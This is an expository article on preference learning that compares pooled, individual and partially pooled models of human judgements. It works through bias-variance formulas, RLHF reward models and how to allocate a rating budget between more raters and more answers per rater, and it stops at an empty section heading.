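# Pooled and individual learners of human preferences: when combining people's data helps and when it fails

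## Learning what people prefer from one person or from many

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that fits a model to people's judgements of options they have seen, to predict how they would judge options they have not seen. The judgements usually come from many people, and people differ, so the designer must decide how much one person's answers should count as evidence about another's. The choices range from a single model for everybody to a separate model for each person.

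In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), 21 people judged whether a blue agent behaved respectfully in short episodes in a simple grid world. The blue agent gathers apples alongside three other agents, and each agent owns one of four orchards. One participant looked only at whether agents kept to their own orchards, while others weighed several things, such as whether the agent collected garbage before apples. A designer training an agent on these answers could fit one model to everyone's answers or a separate model to each person's. The single model would have 21 times as much data as each separate model, but wherever two participants label the same episode differently, it has to be wrong about one of them, even if the same people give more answers.

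### Labels, comparisons and scores

Preference data commonly consists of labels or pairwise comparisons. A label is a yes-or-no verdict on one episode. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two options and picks the better one. Comparisons are useful where nobody can easily write down the ideal answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give tone and politeness as examples. Most people find it much easier to choose between two drafts than to compose the best one. A single ranking can also provide many comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, paid labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

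A reward model turns such data into scores. It assigns a number $r(x, y)$ to an option $y$ in a context $x$ (a response to a prompt, say), and a higher number means that people are more likely to prefer the option. Nobody observes these scores directly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

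The left-hand side is the chance that a person picks $y$ over $y'$. If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if $y$ scores 1 point higher and 88% if $y$ scores 2 points higher. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the chance, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Developers do this by minimising the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all comparisons. A comparison has a loss of 0.13 if the model scores the chosen option 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit. Liu and colleagues note that when the score is a weighted sum of known features, the problem reduces to logistic regression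 on the differences between the two options' features. For text, developers typically replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. For yes-or-no labels, the score of the one episode replaces the difference between two scores.

The formula has no term for the person who answered. If the fitted chance of choosing A over B is 50%, everyone may find the two equally good and pick at random, or half the people may always pick A and the other half always pick B. With one answer from each person, the data look the same either way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard methods assume the first case, treating raters as interchangeable and conflicting answers as noise around a shared truth.

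### Three learners, one fitting problem

Let there be $m$ people who give $n$ answers each. Person $j$ has a set of parameters $\theta_j$ (the feature weights, for instance), and $f_j(\theta_j)$ is the average loss on that person's own answers. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, start from a general problem of this kind:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m} \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(\theta_j)$$

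Without further conditions, the sum splits into $m$ separate problems, because each person's parameters appear only in that person's term. Each problem gives an individual learner, a model fitted only to one person's answers. Requiring $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = \dots = \theta_m$ gives the pooled learner, one model fitted to everyone's answers, which makes the same prediction for every person.

Partial pooling covers any method that gives each person their own estimate but lets other people's data influence it. Duan and Wang get there by replacing the strict equality with a penalty:

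$$\min_{\gamma,\,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m} \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big[ f_j(\theta_j) + \lambda \,\lVert \theta_j - \gamma \rVert \Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a shared centre, also estimated in the fit, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each person's distance from it is penalized. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the individual learner, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes everyone's estimate equal to $\gamma$.

Suppose three people rate how much it bothers them when the agent enters a neighbour's orchard, and their average ratings are 2, 3 and 7. Let the loss be half the average squared distance between a person's ratings and the estimate for that person.

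| Learner | Condition on the personal parameters | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | none ($\lambda = 0$) | 2, 3, 7 |
| Partial pooling | penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 2.5, 3, 6.5 |
| Pooled | all equal ($\lambda \geq 3$) | 4, 4, 4 |

If 7 is the third person's true view, the pooled estimate is off by 3 points no matter how many ratings the three people supply, an error called pooling bias. The individual learner doesn't have this bias, but with only a few ratings, its estimate of 7 could easily be due to chance. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that a personal reward model has high variance because each person supplies little data, while naive pooling assumes that people are alike, which they rarely are.

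*Gap Minimization for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer* (2022) describes another compromise between separate models and one pooled model. It splits each model into a shared part and a personal part and penalises the size of both. A very heavy penalty on the shared part leaves separate models, while a very heavy penalty on the personal parts leaves one pooled model. Statisticians call these extremes no pooling and complete pooling, and call the range between them partial pooling. *Inter-turbine Modelling of Wind-Farm Power using Multi-task Learning* (2025) applies the same terms to wind turbines, and notes that under partial pooling the units with little data gain the most, because their models also draw on data from units with plenty.

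Every learner except the pooled one needs a record of who gave each answer. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that this requirement is easy to meet, since an anonymous rater number beside each comparison is enough. Whoever collected the data had this information at the time, but a dataset published without it can be used only for the pooled learner.

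### Predicting a person and predicting a population

"Predicting what people prefer" can mean predicting each person's choices or predicting the average choice of a population, such as the share of people who would pick option A. A pooled learner estimates the population average. Barreto and colleagues define this formally as the average, over everyone in the population, of each person's probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$.

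They illustrate the difference with a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. Suppose each person always makes the same choice. A pooled learner with enough data will predict 51%, which is exactly right for the population but nearly useless for predicting individuals. On average, it gives a probability of 0.50 to the choice a person actually makes, no better than a coin flip. A system that acts on this prediction can always show the majority's response, which fails 49% of people every time, or mix the two responses in proportion, which fails everyone about half the time.

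Barreto and colleagues use a game to show how much can be gained from knowing the person. A player picks one of two responses and wins if a randomly drawn user prefers it. Let $z$ be the probability that a given user prefers the first response. A player who must pick before seeing the user can win with probability at most $\max(\mathbb{E}z,\, 1-\mathbb{E}z)$. A player who picks afterwards can win with probability $\mathbb{E}\max(z,\, 1-z)$, which is never smaller. Suppose there are two equally common users, with $z = 0.9$ and $z = 0.2$. The average is 0.55, so the first player wins 55% of the time, while the second wins 85%. But if the two users have $z = 0.9$ and $z = 0.6$, both players win 75% of the time, because both users lean towards the first response. So when the goal is to choose a response, pooling hurts only if users favor different responses, not if they favor the same one with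 different strengths.

Economists who model consumer choice have encountered the same split. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (2025) tests models on choices between travel modes and between free, paid and no vaccination. It scores each model by the probability it gave to the option a person actually chose, and by its error in predicting market shares. It mainly warns that a better fit to repeated choices by the same people is no evidence of better predictions of single choices.

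Research on text labelling long pursued the second goal by default, treating the majority vote as the truth. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, instead predicted each annotator's judgement separately, using a representation of the text that all annotators shared. Across seven yes-or-no classification tasks, this did as well as or better than merging the labels before training. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports larger gains on possibly hateful statements. Modelling individual annotators improved predictions by 22% over a baseline that ignored who was rating, both for each annotator's own ratings and for the average rating among members of the group that a statement targeted. A content moderator may well need that group average, which is neither one person's view nor the whole population's.

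An estimate of preferences can describe an average, a subgroup or a single person. Liu and colleagues regard choosing among these as the central statistical problem that disagreement raises, and the choice has to come first. A personal assistant needs an estimate for its user, but a self-driving car that shares the road with everyone has to follow one policy. Blair and colleagues see a use for separate models even for the car, because a designer can combine them by an explicit rule, such as one that protects the worst-off, whereas a pooled fit averages implicitly. An individual learner cannot make predictions for someone who has not yet answered anything, while a pooled learner can at least offer the average.

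### Counting answers per person and in all

Whether one learner needs less data than another can depend on whether one counts answers per person or answers in total. With 9 people and 30 answers each, every individual learner is trained on 30 answers, while the pooled learner is trained on all $m \times n = 270$. Blair and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of answers per participant, and they note in their captions that the model fitted to everyone had nine times the number shown in one study and 21 times in the other. At the right-hand edge of the second plot, the pooled model's point at 30 therefore represents 630 answers.

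Suppose a pooled learner reaches some level of accuracy with 10 answers from each of nine people, and an individual learner needs 30 answers from one person to match it. The pooled learner is three times as efficient when measured by answers per person, but only a third as efficient when measured by total answers, because it uses 90 rather than 30.

Whether the number of answers per person or the total number matters more depends on what is scarce. If people lose patience after ten questions, the number per person matters more. If the designer pays for every answer and has only one person to serve, the total matters more, and the individual learner is cheaper because it needs 30 answers rather than 90. If the designer has to serve all nine people, the pooled learner is cheaper, because it still needs 90 answers while nine individual learners need 270. The pooled learner needs no more answers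 to serve a tenth person who resembles the others.

### One reward model for all raters

The choice between these learners matters well beyond grid worlds because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard stage in training chatbots. Raters compare a language model's outputs, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly. The reward model has normally been a pooled learner. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe the standard recipe as one model trained on the aggregate comparisons of many crowdworkers, and they ask whose values such a model encodes. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most preference tuning still uses Bradley-Terry models. Direct preference optimisation, a popular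 alternative without a separate reward model, still assumes a single underlying score.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an influential example of pooling, and they agreed with one another 73% of the time. To test whether a pooled reward model could predict new people's preferences, the researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for contractors in the training groups and 69.6% for those left out. The small drop suggests that pooling worked well within this workforce, but OpenAI had chosen the contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers and had given them all the same detailed instructions. To save money, OpenAI also had just one contractor label each comparison in most cases, so the data could not show where a second would have disagreed. *Training language models to follow instructions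 with human feedback* acknowledges that aligning a model to labellers' average preference may not be desirable where they disagree.

Later training can also amplify the reward model's errors. In the idealised version of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the model's original odds between two responses by $e^{\beta \Delta r}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher reward. If 51% of raters prefer one response, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is only 0.04. When the two responses start out equally likely, training raises the favoured one's probability to 60% at $\beta = 10$ and 98% at $\beta = 100$, so users can see it almost every time even though raters were almost evenly split.

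A larger reward model doesn't solve the problem either, since it still has no information about who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested leading reward models on the preferences of individual users. They did better than chance, presumably because personal tastes partly overlap with general ones, but fell far short of the near-perfect accuracy that the benchmark allows. The 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 did notably worse than the 7-billion-parameter version in every domain.

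## How pooling lowers random error and adds bias

A pooled learner is biased, but it is often the better choice for someone who has answered only a few questions. A simple model with one number per person shows when this is true. Suppose person $j$ has a true value $\theta_j$, such as how much trespassing in the orchards bothers them on a rating scale. Each of the $m$ people gives $n$ ratings, and each rating equals that person's true value plus random noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The noise represents anything that would make the same person answer differently on another occasion, such as inattention or a misclick.

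### The two error formulas

The individual learner estimates $\theta_j$ by averaging person $j$'s own ratings. Averaging $n$ independent ratings divides the noise variance by $n$, so its mean squared error (the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth) is

$$\text{individual error} = \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The pooled learner's estimate is the average of all $m \times n$ ratings. Write $\bar\theta$ for the mean of the true values and $\bar\varepsilon$ for the average of all the noise. For person $j$, the pooled estimate misses by

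$$(\bar\theta - \theta_j) + \bar\varepsilon.$$

Squaring this gives the squared distance between the person and the group, the squared noise, and a cross term that averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. The noise has variance $s^2/(mn)$, since it is an average over $mn$ ratings. The squared distances, averaged over the $m$ people, are the between-person variance $V$. So

$$\text{pooled error, averaged over people} = V + \frac{s^2}{mn}.$$

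Pooling therefore cuts the random error by a factor of $m$ and adds $V$. *Multi-Task Learning with Covariate-Overlap Regularization* (Sui, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact decomposition of this kind for a far more flexible method and reaches the same conclusion, that pooling improves prediction when it reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias.

### The crossover point

Pooling wins as long as $V + s^2/(mn) < s^2/n$. Solving for $n$ gives

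$$n < \frac{s^2}{V}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right),$$

and the right-hand side is the crossover point. Take $s^2 = 1$, $V = 0.04$ and $m = 21$. A single rating then typically misses the person's true value by 1 point, while people's true values typically lie 0.2 points from the group mean. The crossover is $25 \times 20/21 = 23.8$, or about 24 answers each.

| Answers per person | Individual error | Pooled error |
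|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.045 |
| 24 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.040 |

The pooled learner's error is a quarter of the individual learner's when each person gives five answers, but about 40 times as large when each gives 1,000. The pooled error hardly changes because 105 ratings already remove most of the noise. What remains is $V$, so more ratings cannot bring the error below 0.04. In *Forecasting with panel data*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024) prove the equivalent result for economic forecasts. The error from ignoring differences between units persists even when both the number of units and the length of each unit's record grow without limit.

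The ratio $s^2/V$ is the number of a person's own ratings that would be as informative about that person as the exact group mean. Here it is 25. If people agree more closely and $V$ falls to 0.01, the ratio rises to 100 and the crossover rises to about 95. If $V$ is zero, the pooled error is $1/m$ of the individual error at every $n$, so there is no crossover.

The number of people matters much less. With $V = 0.04$, the crossover is 12.5 for two people, 20 for five and just under 25 for a thousand. Adding people reduces only the noise in the group mean, which is already small once the group has a few dozen ratings.

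Duan and Wang analyse the same problem with noise variance 1, but measure disagreement by $\delta$, the furthest that anyone's true value lies from a common centre. The individual error is $1/n$ and the pooled error is of order $1/(mn) + \delta^2$. Because $\delta$ describes the most distant person rather than the average one, $\delta^2$ is at least as large as $V$, so their rate is more conservative. They also prove that no method, even one that knows $\delta$, can guarantee an error smaller than a fixed fraction of the smaller of $1/n$ and $1/(mn) + \delta^2$.

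So in the worst case, no learner can beat the better of the two simple learners by more than a constant factor. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) reach this conclusion in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* for a wider class of models that includes logistic regression. (Federated learning trains models across many phones or hospitals without collecting their raw data in one place.) They compare a measure of disagreement like $V$ with a threshold, the number of participants divided by the total number of data points, which is $1/n$ when each participant contributes $n$ points.

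A designer can use this result without knowing $V$. Chen and colleagues suggest training both learners, measuring their errors on held-out answers and keeping the better one. They also caution that a third option may still be needed, because their analysis ignores constant factors that matter in practice. Near the crossover, where both learners do equally badly, estimators that choose the degree of pooling from the data can have a clearly lower error than either.

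### Models with many parameters

Most models of preferences have more than one parameter. Agorio, Cerviño and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Learning from Scarce Data via Multi-Task Constrained Optimization*, extend the example to a true value made up of $d$ numbers, where each answer measures all of them with independent noise. The random error adds up over the $d$ numbers, which gives $d s^2/n$ for the individual learner and $d s^2/(mn)$ for the pooled one. If $V$ now stands for the total squared distance over all $d$ numbers, the crossover becomes

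$$n = \frac{d\,s^2}{V}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

With the earlier values of $s^2$, $V$ and $m$, it rises from 24 answers per person at $d = 1$ to 238 at $d = 10$ and 2,381 at $d = 100$. The formula therefore predicts that the more data a model needs, the more answers each person can give before pooling stops helping.

In a regression, where each answer is a single number that depends on $d$ features, the individual error is also roughly $d s^2/n$, provided that $n$ is well above $d$. With fewer answers, the individual learner does worse. For example, 30 answers from one person cannot determine 100 weights, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution, but the 630 combined answers of 21 such people can determine them.

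The prediction depends on $V$ staying fixed as $d$ grows. If every added parameter brings its own disagreement $v$, then $V = dv$, the $d$ cancels, and the crossover is $(s^2/v)(1 - 1/m)$ however large the model is. Complexity favours pooling only if the extra parameters mostly describe things people agree on. This seems plausible for a model that must learn from pictures what garbage looks like and where an orchard ends, since people can agree on both and still disagree about how much trespassing matters.

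Medical data provide some evidence that differences can be concentrated in this way. Xu and Bastani (2021), in *Multitask Learning and Bandits via Robust Statistics*, fitted a separate linear model of diabetes risk for each of 13 hospitals, using 77 features. No hospital differed detectably from the shared model in more than eight coefficients, although a test like this can miss small differences. The hospitals still weren't interchangeable, since a model trained at one hospital scored 0.8 on its own patients and between 0.5 and 0.65 at the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For neural networks, $d$ is better read as a measure of how much data a model needs than as a literal count of weights. The prediction fits what happens when researchers train networks both ways on the same participants' answers.

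The crossover also varies with the question. With one feature, the analysis by Pesaran and colleagues implies an individual error of about $s^2/n$ when the question's feature value equals the average across questions the person has already answered. The error is twice as large one standard deviation from that average and five times as large two standard deviations away, because a mistake in the slope has more effect farther from the average. Pooling should therefore help most on unusual questions, unless people also disagree most about those. In their forecasts of house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas, pooling cut the average squared error by 8% compared with separate models, but separate models did better when the predictors were close to their usual values.

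### Ratings and comparisons

So far each answer has been a number. A yes-or-no label or a choice between two options usually gives less information, which raises the effective $s^2$ and therefore the crossover. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one comparison is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the person picks the first option. Duan and Wang note that the corresponding quantity in logistic regression is at most $1/4$. After $n$ comparisons of the same pair, the estimated gap between the two scores has a variance of about $1/(n\,p(1-p))$, which is at least $4/n$.

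A comparison therefore behaves like a direct measurement of the gap with a noise variance of at least 4. If $V = 0.04$ on this scale and there are 21 people, the crossover is about 95 comparisons each, instead of 24 ratings with noise variance 1. When a person picks one option 90% of the time, the effective noise variance is 11 and the crossover is about 265. Lopsided choices are the least informative because the answer was nearly certain in advance. (These figures are approximations for large $n$. With a handful of comparisons, a person may pick the same option every time, and the estimated gap is then infinite.)

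However, real ratings are often noisier than this comparison assumes. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned people either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items, then converted the numbers into comparisons to count errors the same way. People who compared directly made fewer errors in all seven tasks. When judging distances between cities, they had an error rate of 17% and a median time of 84 seconds, compared with 46% and 305 seconds for people who gave numbers. Advertising taglines have no correct answer, so the researchers counted disagreements instead, and the rates were much closer, at 29% for comparisons and 31% for numbers.

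People evidently don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. Shah and colleagues also show that the estimation error depends on the number of answers and items in the same way for both formats, so which format is better depends on the noise levels. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives thresholds for that choice. Switching to comparisons might therefore raise or lower the effective $s^2$ for a given population.

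The format can change $V$ as well. *PEBS* (2026) observes that annotators use a 0–100 scale differently and proposes a correction for individual raters in reward models. If one person's scores all run ten points higher than another's, a learner that pools raw ratings treats this as disagreement, even when the two would make identical choices. Comparisons cancel the ten-point difference, which lowers $V$ and makes pooling more attractive.

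### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the noise is independent, everyone gives the same number of answers, and the model can represent the preference people share. They also give the squared error in an estimated value, not the share of choices predicted correctly. When everyone favours the same option, pooling need not make any predictions wrong, so individual learners can overtake the pooled one in accuracy much later than in squared error, or never.

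Even a slight correlation among one person's errors limits how much more data from that person can help. Suppose a passing mood shifts all the ratings from one session, so that any two of a person's errors have a correlation of 0.05. The individual learner's error becomes $0.05 + 0.95/n$, which never falls below 0.05. The pooled learner averages over 21 people's moods, so with $V = 0.04$ its error falls to about 0.042 as $n$ grows and is lower than the individual learner's at every $n$. This holds only when predicting the person's answers on another day. If the test questions come from the same session, the test counts the mood as part of the preference and understates the individual learner's error. Averaging over more people doesn't remove errors they share, such as those caused by a picture that misled everyone, so these errors affect both learners.

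A model that is too simple also leaves both learners with an error that more data cannot fix. For example, people may object to taking apples only when the owner is nearby, but the model cannot combine those two facts. If everyone judges the same episodes, this adds much the same error to both learners and the crossover hardly moves. If people judge different episodes, Sui and colleagues point out that this error can look like differences between people. Each person's fitted weights compensate for the missing combination in the episodes that person saw, so people with identical views can appear to disagree.

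Unequal contributions change whom the pooled learner represents. Its estimate is then an average weighted by the number of answers, so a prolific person pulls it towards themselves. *Model-sharing Games* (2020) gives a formula for people drawn at random from a population with variance $\sigma^2$. If person $i$ gives $n_i$ answers and the total is $N$, the expected squared bias for person $j$ is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_{i \neq j} n_i^2 + (N - n_j)^2}{N^2}.$$

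With equal contributions this reduces to $\sigma^2(1 - 1/m)$, the expected value of $V$. If one of the 21 people instead gives 900 answers and the other 20 give five each, with $\sigma^2 = 0.042$ (which corresponds to $V = 0.04$), the squared bias is 0.0004 for the prolific person and 0.076 for everyone else. The pooled learner is then nearly an individual learner for the prolific person, but the other 20 have to use it too. As one person's share of the data approaches 100%, the bias for the others approaches $2\sigma^2$, the average squared gap between two people, and their crossover falls to about 12 answers, half its value under equal contributions.

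A designer can instead weight each person equally by averaging the 21 personal averages, as Agorio and colleagues do in their pooled estimator. In this example, the expected error falls from 0.077 to 0.049 for the 20 and rises from 0.001 to 0.049 for the prolific person. The noise in the pooled estimate also rises, from 0.001 to 0.009, because an average of five ratings now counts as much as an average of 900.

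### The cost to atypical people

Even with equal contributions, the crossover of 24 is an average over people who may be in very different positions. Let $b_j$ be the distance of person $j$'s true value from the group mean. The pooled error for this person is $b_j^2 + s^2/(mn)$, so their own crossover is

$$n_j = \frac{s^2}{b_j^2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

Doubling someone's distance from the mean divides the crossover by four. In the running example, someone 0.1 points from the mean does better with the pooled learner up to about 95 answers, someone 0.2 points away up to 24, and someone 0.4 points away up to six. People also differ in how consistently they answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models with a parameter for how closely an annotator's choices track their underlying scores. A careless annotator's own data is noisier, so pooling helps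 them up to a larger number of answers.

Very different groups can have the same $V$. If 21 people divide almost evenly into two camps about 0.4 points apart, everyone is roughly 0.2 points from the mean and has a crossover near 24 answers. The pooled estimate then fits what *PEBS* describes as an average rater who matches no actual annotator. But $V$ is also 0.04 if 20 people agree perfectly and one person differs from them by 0.94 points. The 20 then do better with pooling until they have given 476 answers each, while the other person does better alone from the second answer on. With ten answers each, the pooled error is 0.007 for each of the 20 and 0.80 for the other person, whose individual learner would have an error of 0.10. The average pooled error is only 0.045, so pooling looks like a clear success even though it is much worse for that person.

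That person's error is 18 times the average. Chen and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, a low average error guarantees very little to any one participant. When everyone contributes equally, one person's error can be as much as $m$ times the average. The harm can also spread to other people, because one outlier can ruin a pooled estimate, as Duan and Wang point out. If the unusual person were 10 points away instead of 0.94, the group mean would move by almost half a point, and the 20 people who agree perfectly would each do better alone after only five answers.

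Pesaran and colleagues find the same unevenness in forecasts of inflation for 187 categories of US consumer prices. Among all the methods they compared, pooling was the most accurate for 20% of the categories and the least accurate for 40%. Separate models were the least accurate for 44%, so neither approach was reliable for every category. They link the risk of very poor pooled forecasts to series whose parameters are far from the average.

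## More people, more answers each, or more distinct questions

The formulas above treat the number of people and the number of answers from each as fixed, but a designer has to choose both. With enough money for 1,000 answers, the designer could get one answer from each of 1,000 people or 50 from each of 20, and could have them all judge the same episodes or different ones. The best choice depends on whether the designer wants to learn the population's average preferences or each person's own.

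### How far the collected answers can mislead

Barreto and colleagues derived a bound that helps with the choice between more people and more answers each. Take any fixed model. Let $L_S$ be its average loss on the collected answers, and $L_D$ its average loss over everyone in the population and every question they might face. The designer can measure only $L_S$. If $m$ people drawn at random give $n$ answers each, and every loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

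$$|L_D - L_S| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln(2/\delta).$$

Here $W$ is the within-person variance, which measures how much the loss varies from one answer to the next for the same person. $B$ is the variance between people's average losses. The proof first averages each person's $n$ losses into a single number. Answers from one person are related, but these $m$ averages are independent because the people were drawn independently. Each average has variance $W/n + B$, so the mean of all $m$ has variance

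$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right).$$

Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives the bound.

Extra answers from the same people shrink $W/n$, because unusually easy and unusually hard questions cancel out, but they don't affect $B$. If 20 raters happen to be easier to predict than most people, asking each of them another 1,000 questions gives a very precise estimate of how well the model predicts those 20, but that estimate is still too optimistic for everyone else. The bound therefore levels off as $n$ grows, whereas adding people shrinks it to zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt{m}$, even with one answer each.

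For a fixed total of $k = mn$ answers, the variance equals $W/k + B/m$. The choice of $m$ and $n$ affects only $B/m$, which is smallest with one answer from each of $k$ people. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting so many raters may not be feasible. Their result also assumes that the model will serve people outside the dataset. If the 20 raters are the only users, there is no need to estimate anyone else's preferences, and the $B/m$ term disappears.

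$B$ is a variance of losses, so it differs from the between-person variance $V$. A model that predicts everyone equally well has $B = 0$ even if people disagree sharply. A personalised model can therefore have a smaller $B$ than a pooled one.

A trained model also isn't fixed in advance, since the designer chose it to fit these same answers. Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to this case by replacing $g$ with $\ln(2N/\delta)$, where $N$ is roughly the number of meaningfully different models that training could have produced. At 95% confidence, going from one model to a million raises this quantity from 3.7 to 17.5. The bound gets looser, but one answer per person is still the best split.

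### A budget of 1,000 answers

The same variance formula applies to the average answer, with $B = V$. Suppose people label episodes as respectful or not, half of all answers are yes, and each person's rate of yes answers typically lies 22 percentage points from 50%. The between-person variance is then 0.05 and the within-person variance is 0.20. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 answers. Its last column gives the squared error when a designer estimates one person's rate from that person's answers alone.

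| People | Answers each | Variance of the population average | Error for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00025 | 0.200 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.00045 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00070 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.00270 | 0.004 |

The estimated population average is typically off by 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 people and 5.2 points with 20, and its variance is 10.8 times as large with 20. For a fixed model whose losses have these variances, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.044 with 1,000 people and 0.215 with 20. Even unlimited answers from the 20 people would lower the 0.215 bound only to 0.211.

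Survey statisticians know the ratio of 10.8 as the design effect, a term that Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. It compares the variance under a given sampling plan with the variance from the same number of independent answers:

$$\frac{(W/n + B)/m}{(W+B)/(mn)} = 1 + (n-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{B}{W+B}.$$

The within-person correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, here $0.05/0.25 = 0.2$. Fifty answers from each of 20 people are therefore equivalent to only about 93 independent answers, which is 1,000 divided by $1 + 49 \times 0.2 = 10.8$. This number cannot exceed $m/\rho = 20/0.2 = 100$, however many questions the 20 people answer.

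Surveys usually apply this formula to people within places or groups. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, so 0.2 is at the high end, although one person's answers may well be more alike than students in the same seminar are. Even tiny correlations matter when clusters are large. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* describes a national survey whose planners expected correlations between 0.005 and 0.036 within local sampling units. They calculated that examining 50 people per unit instead of 40 would raise the design effect by 4–15%, and concluded that adding units was more efficient than adding people to each.

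Ignoring the correlation makes a dataset look more informative than it is. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used real ratings of toxic comments to simulate comparisons between two models, one of them slightly worse by construction. In the original data, the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch. Detecting the difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation drew raters separately for each comment, but 2,500 when it kept the batches together.

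The case for one answer per person assumes that every answer costs the same. In practice, the designer also has to recruit each person and explain the task. If that costs as much as $r$ answers, the variance for a given amount of money is proportional to $(W/n + B)(r + n)$, which is smallest at

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{r\,W}{B}}.$$

In the example, $W/B = 4$. If recruiting someone costs as much as 25 answers, it is best to collect 10 answers from each person. For the same budget, collecting one answer from each person gives 2.7 times the variance of that plan, and collecting 50 gives 1.7 times.

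### What a personal model needs

The last column of the table supports the opposite plan. A single yes-or-no answer puts a person's estimated rate at either 0 or 1, with an expected squared error of 0.20. Using the group average for everyone gives an error of about 0.05. With five answers per person, the error of the individual estimate falls to 0.04, slightly better than the group average, and with 50 it falls to 0.004.

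One answer per person can't show whether people differ, because the data look the same whether everyone picks at random or half always pick one option and half always pick the other. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) uses coins of unknown bias to show how a second answer separates the two cases. On a second flip, fair coins match their first result half the time, while coins that always land the same way match it every time. In the running example, two answers from the same person would agree 60% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone had the same rate. Half of that gap is the between-person variance, 0.05.

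Tian and colleagues prove that $t$ answers per person carry information about only the first $t$ moments of the distribution of rates (the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^t$, where $p$ is a person's rate). Two answers per person are enough to estimate how spread out the rates are, but not to tell whether people form two camps or a continuous range with the same spread. For any fixed $t$, some populations cannot be told apart, however many people answer.

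Collecting only a few answers from each person can still help personal models if people share some structure. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) examines how many answers per person are needed to find good features in a model that reduces each item to $k$ features, the same for everyone, and gives each person their own weights and cut-off. With $k+1$ answers, some choice of weights and cut-off nearly always fits a person's answers perfectly, so the answers provide no evidence about the features. With $k+2$ answers, there may be no perfect fit, which is evidence against the features being tested. Given enough people, these failures are sufficient to identify good features.

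With three features, five answers each can be enough to learn the shared part. Learning one person's own weights takes far more, on the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ answers for an error of $\varepsilon$, or hundreds for three features and an error of 0.1. The result with $k+2$ answers also requires that everyone follows such a rule without mistakes, and the number of people needed grows exponentially with $k$. For real data, the result supports collecting a few answers from each of many people to train the shared part, and more from those who will use a personal model, more than it supports any specific number of answers.

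Fifty answers from each of 20 people have the high variance of a small sample, whether or not the dataset records who gave each answer. Without rater identifiers, though, nobody can calculate the design effect or fit a personal model.

### The same items or different ones

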